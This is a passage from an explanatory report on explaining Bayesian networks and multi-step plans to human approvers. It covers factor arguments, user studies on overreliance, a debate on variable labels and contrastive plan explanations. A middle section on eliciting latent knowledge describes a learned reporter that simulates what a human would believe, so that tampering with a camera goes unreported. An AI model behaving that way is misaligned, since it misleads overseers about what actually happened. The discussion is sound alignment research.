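A 2002 review by Lacave and Díez, which Yuan and colleagues summarise, divides explanations of Bayesian networks into three kinds. Explanation of the model presents the variables, arrows and tables so people can inspect them. Explanation of reasoning shows how the evidence led to a conclusion. Explanation of evidence proposes the unobserved facts that would best account for the observations, such as a disease that would explain a patient's symptoms. Derks and de Waal add a fourth kind, explanation of decisions, which covers whether there is enough evidence to act and what further evidence would help.

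For a numerical plan, the thresholds and the value of information already explain much of the decision. But these explanations start from a probability, and an approver who doubts that probability needs to see the model and reasoning that produced it.

Explaining the model can be as simple as putting each table entry into a sentence. Henrion and Druzdzel's prototype program, QIQ, prints lines such as "Cat commonly (p=0.8) causes allergy." It includes the number because people understand words like "commonly" differently. Nuclear safety engineers and physicians, for instance, mean quite different things by "uncommon".

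Describing a probability only in words can also hide the point at which a plan changes. *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems* (Elsaesser, 2013; first presented in 1987) uses "rather unlikely" for probabilities from 0.19 to 0.27. In the invented reservoir example, the best action changes from no release to a partial release at a probability of 0.2, so the phrase would cover both plans.

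### Following signs and comparing stories

Henrion and Druzdzel based two methods of explaining reasoning on what they heard in the think-aloud sessions. One, qualitative propagation, follows the direction of each change and ignores its size. An arrow gets a plus if the cause makes the effect more likely and a minus if it makes it less likely. Two causes of an observed effect get a minus between them when evidence for one makes the other less likely, which is called explaining away. To find the overall direction, the program multiplies the signs along the path from the evidence to the variable in question.

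For Harry, who is already sneezing and has seen the paw prints, the barking works through four steps:

1. Barking is evidence of a dog (plus).
2. A dog helps to explain the paw prints, so a cat becomes less likely (minus).
3. An allergy attack depends on the cat, so it becomes less likely too (plus, since the two move together).
4. With less reason to blame an allergy for the sneezing, a cold becomes more likely (minus).

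The two minuses cancel, so barking raises the chance of a cold. An approver can challenge any step, for example by pointing out that the dog next door never comes into this room. However, this version of the method handles only two-valued variables in networks with a single path between any two of them. It also doesn't show how far a probability moves, which an approver needs to know when the plan depends on whether it crosses a threshold.

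Comparing scenarios keeps some of the numbers. The program lists the complete stories that fit the evidence and separates those that include a cold from those that don't. It shows the most probable stories in each group and combines the rest into one line, provided they make up less than 15% of the group's probability. When Harry is only sneezing, the result is short:

| Story | Probability |
|---|---|
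| Cold, no cat and so no allergy | 0.47 |
| Other stories with a cold | 0.06 |
| No cold, a cat causes an allergy | 0.48 |

The program then explains why the two main stories are about equally likely. Having a cold is much less likely than not having one (0.08 against 0.92), but having no cat is much more likely than having one (0.9 against 0.1), and the two differences almost cancel. More people in the think-aloud sessions reasoned this way than by following signs. The method also works when several paths join two variables.

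For planning, the weakness of selecting stories by probability is that it leaves out improbable ones. A flood that happens once in fifty storms may be the whole reason for releasing water, yet the program could put it under "other". Henrion and Druzdzel recognise the problem and suggest that, for decisions, a program could weigh a story's consequences as well as its probability. Their medical example is an unlikely story that ends in death.

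### The most relevant explanation

A complete story also assigns a value to every variable, including many that don't matter. Derks and de Waal show this with ASIA, a small network of lung diseases that Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published in 1988 and researchers still use for demonstrations. Smoking can lead to lung cancer and bronchitis, and a visit to Asia can lead to tuberculosis. Cancer or tuberculosis can produce an abnormal X-ray, and all three diseases can cause shortness of breath. For a patient who is short of breath, the most probable complete story includes bronchitis and smoking, but also gives values for the X-ray and the visit to Asia.

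The most probable story can even depend on how finely the modeller divides the options. In an example Yuan and colleagues take from Shimony, Mr Smith goes hiking on his holiday if he is healthy and usually stays at home if he isn't. He survives the holiday. If the model has one value for "hiking", the most probable story is that he was healthy and went hiking. If it lists 100 identical trails separately, each trail gets a hundredth of the probability of hiking, and the most probable story becomes that he was ill and stayed at home.

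Yuan and colleagues' alternative, the most relevant explanation, can leave variables out. It scores each partial story x against the evidence e with the generalised Bayes factor:

GBF(x; e) = P(e | x) / P(e | not x)

The score of a partial story x is the odds of x after the evidence divided by its odds before. The best explanation is the partial story with the highest score. For Mr Smith, that is just that he was healthy, no matter how many trails the model lists.

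A faulty electric circuit shows how the score removes unnecessary details. Current should not get through the circuit, but it does. It could have passed through gate A if A was defective, or through gate B and then either C or D if those gates were defective. Yuan and colleagues' probabilities give these scores:

| Explanation | Probability before | Probability after | GBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is defective | 0.100 | 0.649 | 17 |
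| A is defective | 0.016 | 0.391 | 39 |
| B and C are defective | 0.015 | 0.394 | 43 |
| B and C are defective, A and D are sound | 0.013 | 0.347 | 40 |

A fault in B is the most probable of these explanations, but current cannot get through B alone. The score is higher for faults in B and C together. Adding that A and D are sound lowers the score, so the explanation omits those details.

An explanation can have a high score and still be improbable. If evidence raises the chance of a rare fault from 0.1% to 5%, the score is about 53, higher than any in the table, but the fault is still very unlikely. An engineer might use the score to decide where to look first, but an approver should judge the plan by the probabilities and costs.

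### Arguments that follow the evidence

In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) return to the chain of reasoning but attach a strength to each step. A factor argument is a route, or several combined routes, from the observed facts to the variable the user asks about. At each table along the route, their program combines the table with the changes that have reached it, then divides out what the table would have implied without them. The result is the effect of the evidence, which the program passes to the next table. The program converts the size of each change in the log-odds into a word: "strongly" above 1, "moderately" above 0.5 and "weakly" above 0.1.

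Suppose a patient in the ASIA network has an abnormal X-ray but no tuberculosis, and a doctor asks about lung cancer. The program's argument starts with the X-ray, which makes it much more likely that the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. Since the patient doesn't have tuberculosis, lung cancer becomes much more likely. Ruling out one cause makes the other more likely, which is the reverse of explaining away.

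The two observations have to appear in the same argument. Without a sign of disease, the doctor could infer nothing about cancer from the absence of tuberculosis. Sevilla and colleagues decide whether to combine arguments by multiplying the effects of the separate arguments and comparing the product with the effect of the combined argument. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, the program presents the arguments together. Otherwise, it presents them separately, strongest first.

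They illustrate the test with two fair coins, A and B, and a lamp C that lights only when both land heads. The chance that the lamp is lit starts at one in four, or odds of 1 to 3. Learning that A landed heads multiplies those odds by 3, and so does learning that B did. Multiplying the two effects gives a factor of 9 and a chance of 75%, but the lamp is certain to be lit if both coins landed heads. Treating the arguments as separate therefore gives the wrong answer, so the program has to present them together.

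Combining the separate arguments only approximates the network's answer. Sevilla and colleagues tested this on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables, with 200 random queries for each. They multiplied the starting odds by the effects of all the arguments and compared the results with a standard inference algorithm's. The average error for each network was between 0.07 and 0.14, which they call "somewhat large", and the method tended to overstate the strength of the arguments. The rank correlation was at least 0.92, so the method mostly put the queries in the right order.

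The approximation is accurate only for the ordering, although the paper's conclusion describes it as accurate. In the invented reservoir, the probability of high inflow after a warning on saturated soil is 0.571 and the threshold is 0.6, so an error of 0.07 could change the release. An approver should therefore use the arguments to see where a number came from and take the number itself from the full calculation. The program is also slow on large networks, and Sevilla and colleagues recommend it for networks with about 20 variables and a treewidth of about 2.

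### What readers made of the explanations

Few researchers have tested such explanations on people. Elsaesser ran an early experiment on the common error of ignoring how rare something was before the evidence arrived. If a drug test detects 90% of users, many people conclude that anyone who tests positive has a 90% chance of being a user, however rare drug use is. He gave seven problems of this type to two groups of about 50 technical staff at MITRE, an American research organisation. Participants chose which of five ranges contained the right probability. One group also read a short explanation generated by his program.

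Most people who received no explanations made the usual error, while the answers of those who received them shifted noticeably towards the correct range. But the sample explanations in the paper end by stating the conclusion in words, for example that it is "highly probable" that a chemical causes cancer. Participants could have picked the right range from that phrase without following the reasoning. Elsaesser himself says that the experiment addressed understanding only indirectly.

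Sevilla and colleagues recruited 25 people from their professional network, all in computing or engineering and none of them clinicians. Seven had never heard of Bayesian networks and only two had experience of using them. Each participant saw two of three cases from the ASIA network, and each case came with three explanations. A baseline gave the probability before and after the evidence. A method by Kyrimi and colleagues listed which evidence supported the change and which did not. The remaining explanation used factor arguments. The researchers excluded four participants who had rushed or whose comments showed that they had misunderstood the task. The ratings run from 1 to 5:

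| Explanation | Easy to follow | Helped me understand the change | Times chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.63 | 3.24 | 9 |
| Kyrimi and colleagues | 2.93 | 3.15 | 5 |
| Factor arguments | 3.83 | 4.10 | 27 |

Factor arguments had a statistically significant advantage in understanding, but they were no easier to follow than the baseline. When participants could choose a combination, 19 of 36 votes went to factor arguments with the baseline. Some participants complained that the arguments were too detailed.

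These results are encouraging but measure only what people said about their own understanding. Nobody had to predict what the network would do with new evidence or spot an error in it. The 41 choices also came from 21 people, so the significance test, which treated each choice as independent, probably makes the preference look more certain than it is.

### Whether seeing the model helps people catch its mistakes

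An approver needs to notice when a plan is wrong, and feeling that they understand it may not help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and its coefficients were either shown or hidden. Every version gave the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour between them had to come from the presentation.

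Participants who saw the clear two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-input model. Most would have done better to follow the model.

The experiment tested error detection with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored how few bedrooms there were, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, found the same result. For a less extreme apartment, with two bathrooms, the two groups stayed about equally close to the model's price.

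Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details of the model had distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned that there was a model, and those with a clear model then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of the clear model nearly disappeared. These results suggest that transparency does harm mainly when it distracts people from the case. An approver might be less easily distracted than these participants, who were laypeople.

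The amount people have to read seems to matter too. People were worst at guessing the predictions of the clear eight-input model. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) found that explanations did not help people predict even a linear model's output. Participants could edit the text examples and watch the predictions and explanations change, yet they did only slightly better than chance. The model had weights for individual words, so it was much harder to keep in mind than one with two coefficients. A Bayesian network with hundreds of table entries could present the same difficulty.

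Some evidence is more favourable. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicted demand for bicycles with a model that was either transparent or opaque. The average error was 108.75 with the transparent model and 115.90 with the opaque one, a difference of about 6% that was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.090). Even a significant difference would not show whether people had become better at catching errors. As *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out, anything that makes people follow a mostly correct system more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad.

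Recent studies of other AI systems have found that people often accept wrong advice even when they can see the reasons for it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared raters working alone with raters helped by a model. When the model was wrong, showing raters its evidence, reasoning and judgments together cut the odds of a correct answer by roughly half. Showing only its overall judgment had no statistically significant effect.

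Doctors can be misled as well. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure, and their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw a biased model's predictions with explanations. The explanations failed to prevent this drop, and *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) interprets the experiment the same way. The experiment doesn't show that the explanations caused the drop, because the figure combines their effect with that of the predictions. Neither study tested a transparent model whose steps people could recompute, so they are only indirect evidence about Bayesian networks.

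*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests that such failures may occur because information about how a system reasons is not evidence about the case. It cites Fok and Weld's view that transparency helps most when people can use it to confirm or reject an answer. A Bayesian network has an advantage if the approver can compare its table entries with records or an engineer's knowledge. She cannot make that check using only a fluent account of how the evidence moved through the network.

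The order in which she sees things may matter as much. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Participants who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same overreliance. Together with the third apartment experiment, this result suggests asking an approver or engineer to estimate the most important table entries before seeing the network's values, then looking into any large disagreement. Neither Elsaesser nor Sevilla and colleagues planted a mistake in a network for their participants to find, so the evidence for this procedure comes from experiments with other kinds of model.

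## Whether the variables mean what their names say

To check a table entry against the records, an approver has to know what the variable stands for, and she usually relies on its name. But a Bayesian network's calculations don't use the names. In the forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued from this that Bayesian networks are no easier to interpret than neural networks. Readers disputed his argument in the comments.

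### The argument from labels

Wentworth's reasoning has three premises:

1. The mathematics of a Bayesian network does not depend on its labels.
2. Interpreting a model means connecting its internal quantities to things in the world.
3. Without the labels, a reader would have to work out what each variable stands for, which is the same problem that researchers face with the units of a deep network.

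He concludes that people are no better at solving this problem for one kind of model than for the other. His example is a well-known graph from Pearl's work, in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler. The same graph could describe how well he sleeps, or nothing in particular:

| Sprinkler | Sleep | No names |
|---|---|---|
| Season affects sprinkler use | Season affects room temperature | A affects B |
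| Season affects rain | Season affects exercise | A affects C |
| Sprinkler and rain affect whether the pavement is wet | Temperature and exercise affect sleep quality | B and C affect D |
| A wet pavement affects how slippery it is | Sleep quality affects the next day's productivity | D affects E |

A reader can use the variables' names to explain that the pavement is wet because it rained, and that rain is common in spring. Without the names, she can say only that D is likely because C happened, and that C is common when A has a certain value. Wentworth adds that names can do harm, because a reader who sees "sprinkler" on a variable thinks she knows what the variable means. With a deep network, it is at least obvious to her that she doesn't know.

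### How much of it holds

The network's calculations don't depend on what its variables are called. If someone swapped the names "storm" and "soil" in the invented reservoir network, the chance of high inflow after a warning would still be 0.429, but a reader would think that forecasters issue warnings because the ground is wet.

But a variable is usually connected to the world by more than its name. Some replies under the post pointed out that in a hand-built system, "season" may come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. Anyone who deleted the name "sprinkler" could still trace the variable to the valve and find out what it was. It would be as obscure as a unit deep inside a neural network only if the connection to the sensor were removed too.

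The premise about interpretation is incomplete. One reply distinguished how a model's parts combine to produce its output from what those parts stand for. Lipton's levels of transparency include both. If the variables had no names, the reservoir's operator could still recompute the expected cost of 22.9 and find that the best action changes at probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. But she couldn't judge whether a 0.3 chance of flooding was reasonable, or know whom to ask about it. Another comment imagined researchers discovering that a neural network's internal calculation amounts to inference in a huge Bayesian network. That would be great progress even if nobody knew what the variables meant, and people who start with a Bayesian network already have that understanding of its calculation.

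A model's size matters at least as much as whether its variables have meaningful names. A reply to Wentworth's post compared a probabilistic model that solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters to a deep network that needs 5,000. The deep network is plainly harder to interpret. With a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, the larger model may still be harder to interpret, but the difference hardly matters because nobody can interpret either one. Another reader thought that a network with a billion variables would overwhelm people even if every variable had a perfect written description. Names therefore aren't enough to make a very large network interpretable, while a very small one can be interpreted without them, because a person with the original records could match five anonymous columns to five known quantities in an afternoon.

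One reader objected that people who build a model by hand choose what each symbol stands for and how it relates to the system's inputs. Wentworth replied that his argument also applies to ordinary software, where variables often stop matching their names, and that many common bugs are of this kind. He agreed that the problem is much worse in a computer-generated system of the same size. A reader answered that this conceded the objection. Nobody had claimed that probabilistic models were perfectly interpretable, the reader said, and a mismatch caused by human error seems easier to repair than one caused by an opaque labelling process.

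Wentworth answered that a fair comparison must let both systems learn their structure. A Bayesian network could in principle solve any problem that a deep network solves, in the extreme case by containing a deep network, but not if a person has to write all of it by hand. If a training program writes the Bayesian network instead, the variables it adds have no names.

Wentworth's argument seems right for problems that only a learned model can handle. It applies much less to the invented reservoir network, which has fewer than 20 numbers, all supplied by people who knew what they were describing. Whether a model that small plans well enough is a separate question. If it does, the only part of the argument that still applies is that somebody has to check that the variables' names are accurate.

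### What would check a name

The right check depends on where the variable came from. Some variables are measurements, some are categories that experts defined, and some are hidden variables that a training program added.

The name "rain gauge" is accurate as long as the gauge's readings follow the rain. The operator can check this by pouring in a known amount of water and by comparing the readings with those of a nearby gauge. She has to repeat the check because instruments fail after installation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) gives the example of a weather station whose anemometer has jammed and always shows "no wind". A system that treats the reading as the actual wind will repeat the error, while a better one will estimate the wind from the other measurements. A Bayesian network can do the same for rain if it has separate variables for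 the rain and the gauge's reading, and includes a small probability that the gauge is faulty. A dry reading during a severe storm then counts partly as evidence that the gauge is broken.

Somebody has to choose what depth and degree of wetness count as "saturated soil", since an instrument reading alone can't settle it. A reasonable check is to write the definition down and have two people separately classify the same past dates. If they often disagree, the term doesn't have a single meaning in the table. The approver should also find out whether the people who filled in the table use the same definition as those who take the readings.

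A mismatch can change the plan without producing a single wrong sum. Suppose, in the invented reservoir, that a hydrologist filled in the inflow table while thinking of ground soaked to a depth of a metre, but the operator's probe sits just below the surface. The probe always reads wet when the ground is soaked, and also 40% of the time when it isn't. Since the ground is soaked half the time, a wet reading means soaked ground with probability

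0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.71

With no warning and a wet reading, the operator enters "saturated", gets a 0.221 chance of high inflow and makes a partial release. The true chance is 0.71 × 0.221 + 0.29 × 0.064 = 0.176, which is below the threshold of 0.2. The expected cost is 14.1 for releasing nothing and 15.3 for the partial release. The partial release would be right only if the probe gave false wet readings less than about 16% of the time.

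It therefore helps to name a variable after what someone measures. Wentworth's readers discussed a hand-written program that detects trees by finding green pixels. One called it interpretable because anyone reading the code can see that it will fail in autumn. The reply was that it isn't interpretable as a tree detector, because it doesn't track trees. Calling it a "green-pixel counter" would have avoided the disagreement. Similarly, the operator could call her variable "wet probe reading", make the soil its parent and enter the 40%.

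Hidden variables are the hardest to check. Suppose a program fits a network to the reservoir's records and adds a hidden variable with two values, A and B, because the same rain produces more inflow on some days than on others. An analyst sees that inflow is higher under A and calls the variable "wet ground". The fit gives little support for that name. Swapping A and B throughout the tables leaves the probability of every record unchanged, so even which value is called A is arbitrary. The variable might instead stand for winter, when the ground is usually wet.

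The analyst can tell these readings apart in a wet summer or a dry winter, but not in ordinary summers and winters. She can also set the variable to A and then to B and see which predictions change. If the expected air temperature changes along with the inflow, "winter" is probably the better name. The best test is to measure directly what the variable is supposed to represent. Friedl and colleagues recall that astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Galle found it about one degree from its calculated position.

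### Eliciting latent knowledge

Testing whether a variable matches its name in unusual cases works only if people can tell what happened in those cases. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, asks what to do when they can't.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a vault that protects a diamond. A learned predictor takes in the camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Another program searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't have predicted the picture so accurately. The problem is to extract that information from the predictor.

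For most of the report, they assume that the predictor works by inference in a Bayesian network. They expect a real predictor to be messier, but argue that a method that fails in this simple case isn't good enough. The predictor then has everything that makes a Bayesian network attractive except named variables, so this case directly tests Wentworth's claim about learned networks. The human judge also has a Bayesian network, usually a much smaller one, with variables such as "where the diamond is". A third component, the reporter, answers people's questions using the predictor's calculations.

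There are two ways in which the reporter might do this:

- The direct translator works out each human variable from the predictor's own variables. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and reports whether it lies inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person would believe after seeing them. If the tampering is good enough, it answers that the diamond is safe.

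The same thing could happen at the invented reservoir. A learned model predicts what the control panel will show after an order to open the gate, and the operator asks whether the gate will really open. If the gate will jam but the panel will show "open", the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes.

Training may not separate the translator from the simulator, because it compares the reporter's answers only with labels that people supply. Suppose the operator's staff label 1,000 past days and the panel was right on all of them. Both reporters then score 1,000 out of 1,000, so training has no basis for choosing between them. If the gate had jammed on five of those days and the staff had trusted the panel, the simulator would still score 1,000 but the translator would score 995, and training would favour the simulator.

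Christiano and colleagues tried to break the tie with better data. An engineer could secretly jam the gate and label the day herself, so that a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get it wrong. But a reporter that imitates a well-informed person, drawing every conclusion such a person could draw, would catch any fault the engineer could devise. It would go wrong only on faults that no person understands, which nobody can stage or label. They also considered having AI systems teach people more about the world, or give them the best-predicting network outright. In the worst case, which they call an ontology mismatch, that network has no variables resembling "diamond" or "robber", so a reader could not match those names to anything in it.

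They also tried to make training favour the translator for reasons other than its answers. One idea was to penalise complexity, since a simulator has to contain the whole human network while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. However, the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, a rule for finding people among them could be longer than the entire human network.

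Another idea was to penalise a reporter during training for using the last steps of the predictor's calculation. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, whereas the simulator normally has to wait for the finished video. The counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera first and decides afterwards whether to steal, because what people will believe is then settled before the fate of the diamond is, and the simulator can answer first.

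None of the proposals survived in the worst case. Christiano nevertheless put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### What researchers have found since

The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals in early 2022. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. The proposals did not settle the problem, and in 2024 its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* listed most of the original report's approaches as ones the group no longer pursued.

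Friedl and colleagues have since proved that part of this difficulty exists, using influence diagrams whose arrows represent causes. They define an honest answer as the value to which the system assigns the highest probability. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that gives the best-scoring answers in all circumstances will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that does not favor any one of several equally capable systems may still produce a simulator.

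The theorems are narrower than the paper's title suggests. They show that training with an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training may produce a simulator, but not that it will, and they do not rule out methods that look inside the system. They also assume that the system and its developers share the same variables, so they do not address the ontology mismatch. One proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), is to change what training favours by training a model under many different qualities of oversight, in the hope that it will then answer as if to an ideal evaluator.

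Methods that examine a network's internal activity have had some success when researchers already know the correct answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a quantity from a network's internal activity, could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one.

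A probe can also seem to discover more than it does. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe scored 0.964 on arguments with a logical structure it had not seen before. This score is the chance of ranking a valid conclusion above an invalid one, and 0.5 is guesswork. Most of the information was also in the model's output. Ranking conclusions by the gap between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" achieved 0.887 without a probe, and moving the cut-off between the two answers raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

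Their comparisons suggest that a probe should justify naming a learned variable only if it beats what one can learn without looking inside the model. Counting the words that a conclusion shared with its premises scored 0.759 on the same task. On a second task, following a long path across a grid, the probe scored only 0.58, so there was little for it to find. All these experiments depend on researchers knowing the right answers. Where people can be fooled, a probe trained on their labels could learn to find what people believe, just as a reporter could.

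Sometimes asking a model is enough to learn what it believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares a single probability that a model states with a belief inferred from many of its responses. For the best models, the stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the inferred belief, but for weak models it did much worse. This shows that capable models' statements largely agree with the rest of their behaviour. A human simulator could be just as consistent, so the agreement doesn't show whether the beliefs are about the diamond or about what people will think of it.

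The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to the reasons behind a prediction in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which aims to distinguish a model that expects to see the diamond because it will still be there from one that expects the same picture because someone will have tampered with the camera. In Christiano's *returning to arc* (2026), the plan is to find explanations of how a trained network produces its behaviour, then use them to predict what it will do in new conditions. This depends on such explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviour itself, which he considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

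## Answering "why not another plan?" when the plan has many steps

So far, the operator of the invented reservoir has made one decision per storm, and an approver could judge it by comparing three expected costs. Most numerical plans have many steps, and one step is often chosen because of a later one, as when the planner reversed a transformer's current hours before the evening peak. If an approver would prefer a different step, the operator has to work out how that step would change the rest of the plan.

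### Working backwards from the last step

A Markov decision process models a sequence of decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward or penalty for each action in each state. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything from the past that still matters. For a reservoir, the state might include the lake's level, the wetness of the soil and the latest forecast.

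The lowest expected cost from a state s onwards, V(s), satisfies Bellman's equation:

V(s) = minimum over actions a of [ c(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here c is the immediate cost, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. The equation defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. If the plan has a last step, one can compute the values backward from there, since nothing follows it.

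Suppose the operator of the invented reservoir has two days to release water before a storm that may arrive on Tuesday night. She can release one unit a day, and each unit counts as a loss of 10. On Tuesday morning she will learn whether the storm is still coming (probability 0.4) or has turned aside. If it comes, the probability of a flood is 0.8 if she has released nothing, 0.75 after one unit and 0.2 after two. One unit lowers the risk only slightly because it makes too little room for the storm's water. A flood counts as a loss of 100, and γ is 1.

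She begins with Tuesday. If the storm has turned aside, she should release nothing more. If it is still coming, the expected costs from that morning on are:

| Monday's action | Release on Tuesday | Hold on Tuesday | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released one unit | 10 + 20 = 30 | 75 | Release |
| Held | 10 + 75 = 85 | 80 | Hold |

She can now compare Monday's actions, assuming that she will make the better choice on Tuesday:

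- release on Monday: 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22
- hold on Monday: 0.4 × 80 = 32

The best policy is to release a unit on Monday and another on Tuesday if the storm is still coming.

Monday's release would be a mistake on its own, because it costs 10 and lowers the expected flood loss by only 2, from 32 to 30. It is worthwhile because it makes Tuesday's release worthwhile, so an approver who considers only the effect of Monday's release would reject it. She should also ask whether the staff on duty on Tuesday will follow the plan. If the chance that they release the second unit when the storm is coming is below about 44%, holding the water on Monday has the lower expected cost.

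### Turning the question into a constraint

A contrastive answer compares the plan with the best plan that does what the questioner suggests. Suppose an approver asks why the operator in the one-day example doesn't hold the water back after a warning. Holding it back would raise expected flood damage by 21.5 and reduce the loss of water by only 10, so the expected cost would rise by 11.5. The approver can then see that holding the water back would be better only if she valued the released water at more than 21.5, over twice the operator's figure.

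When a plan has several steps, the operator must plan again after adding the constraint. If the approver forbids Monday's release, keeping the old rule for Tuesday would give an expected cost of 34. But a single release on Tuesday isn't worthwhile, so the best plan without Monday's release is to hold on both days, at an expected cost of 32. Comparing the original plan with the one that keeps Tuesday's old rule would exaggerate the original plan's advantage.

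In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup and colleagues built a program that answers "why not another plan?" for plans with timed actions. The user picks a question from a menu, the program adds a matching constraint to the planning problem, and the original planner solves the new problem. A separate checker confirms that the new plan is also valid under the original model. The user sees both plans side by side, with the differences in colour, and can then ask about either one.

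The program needs no special planner because it builds the constraint into the goal. To force an action, it adds a goal that only that action can achieve. To forbid one, it adds a condition that holds at the start, must still hold at the end, and becomes false if the action takes place.

Their main example is a warehouse with six shelves in a ring, where two robots named Tom and Jerry must move two pallets. A robot that isn't carrying anything must prepare a shelf before a pallet can go on it. Two robots cannot occupy the same place. The original plan takes 20.003 minutes. Tom prepares both destination shelves, then drives to another shelf where it has nothing to do, while Jerry delivers both pallets.

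If the user forbids Tom's last trip, which looks pointless, the plan takes 23.502 minutes, about three and a half minutes longer. Without that trip, Tom blocks the shelf where Jerry would have delivered the second pallet, so Tom itself has to go back and fetch that pallet. The colours show which actions changed, but the user has to work out that Tom was blocking the shelf.

Other questions about the same plan get different kinds of answer:

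| The user's alternative | Result |
|---|---|
| Tom prepares the second shelf at least eight minutes later | The plan takes about 7.5 minutes longer, because Jerry must wait for Tom to leave |
| Tom picks up a pallet when it should be preparing the first shelf | No plan works, because both robots are carrying pallets and neither can prepare a shelf |
| Tom also prepares a shelf that neither pallet needs | The plan takes 23.004 minutes, and the extra action contributes nothing |

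The useless action in the last row meets the constraint but doesn't test the user's idea, since she presumably thought the shelf could serve some purpose. Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter constraint under which the action had to contribute to a goal. The planner then had Tom put a pallet down on the extra shelf and pick it up again, which raised the plan's cost to 29.003. The action was still redundant, because the plan remained valid when the preparation, the unloading and the reloading were removed together.

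### Alternatives that turn out better, or never turn up

The comparison is exact in the two-day reservoir because the backward calculation considers every possibility. Planners for larger problems often stop at a good plan without proving it is the best. Krarup and colleagues tested the effect with 840 randomly generated questions about 12 problems from planning competitions, including scheduling a space-station crew and running lifts, and usually allowed the planner three minutes.

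Adding a constraint increased the time by a median of less than four seconds for each of the plotted problems. Many constraints on the harder problems led to better plans than the original. The largest improvement cut 84.83 from a plan's duration of 256.171, or about a third. In such a case, the answer to "why not another plan?" is that the planner missed a better one. The questions were chosen at random, not to target weaknesses in the plan, so an expert's objections might lead to more improvements.

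The same limitation applies when the alternative looks worse, since the planner may have missed a better version of it. In 86 of the 840 cases, it found no plan within the time limit. It failed most often on questions that ruled out an action, in 30 of 120 cases. If the planner finds no plan for an approver's suggestion, she therefore cannot conclude that none exists.

This problem is worse in hybrid systems, where quantities such as a water level change continuously between discrete events such as the opening of a gate. In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) points out that planning for them is undecidable in general, which means no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. He proposes adding a bounded reachability analysis, which checks whether the system can reach the goal within a fixed limit. If it cannot, the approver has proof that her suggestion fails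 within that limit, which is much better evidence than an unsuccessful search.

A long plan also has many alternatives that are almost as good. A 14-day schedule with three possible releases a day has 4,782,969 versions, and many differ only in which day the same water leaves the lake. A contrastive answer may then be that the approver's version scores 0.1 units worse, which is less than the error in the table entries. The operator would do better to tell her that the model provides no good basis for preferring either version, and let her choose on other grounds.

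Some questions have no matching constraint. The warehouse user cannot directly ask why a pallet took so long to move between shelves, because the planning language has no term for the time between two actions. Krarup and colleagues suggest approaching such a question by adding a series of constraints that bring the actions closer together. This works only if the model includes what the user cares about. An approver worried about fish below the dam cannot express her concern in a model that covers only floods and water supply.

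### The fewest terms that prove an action best

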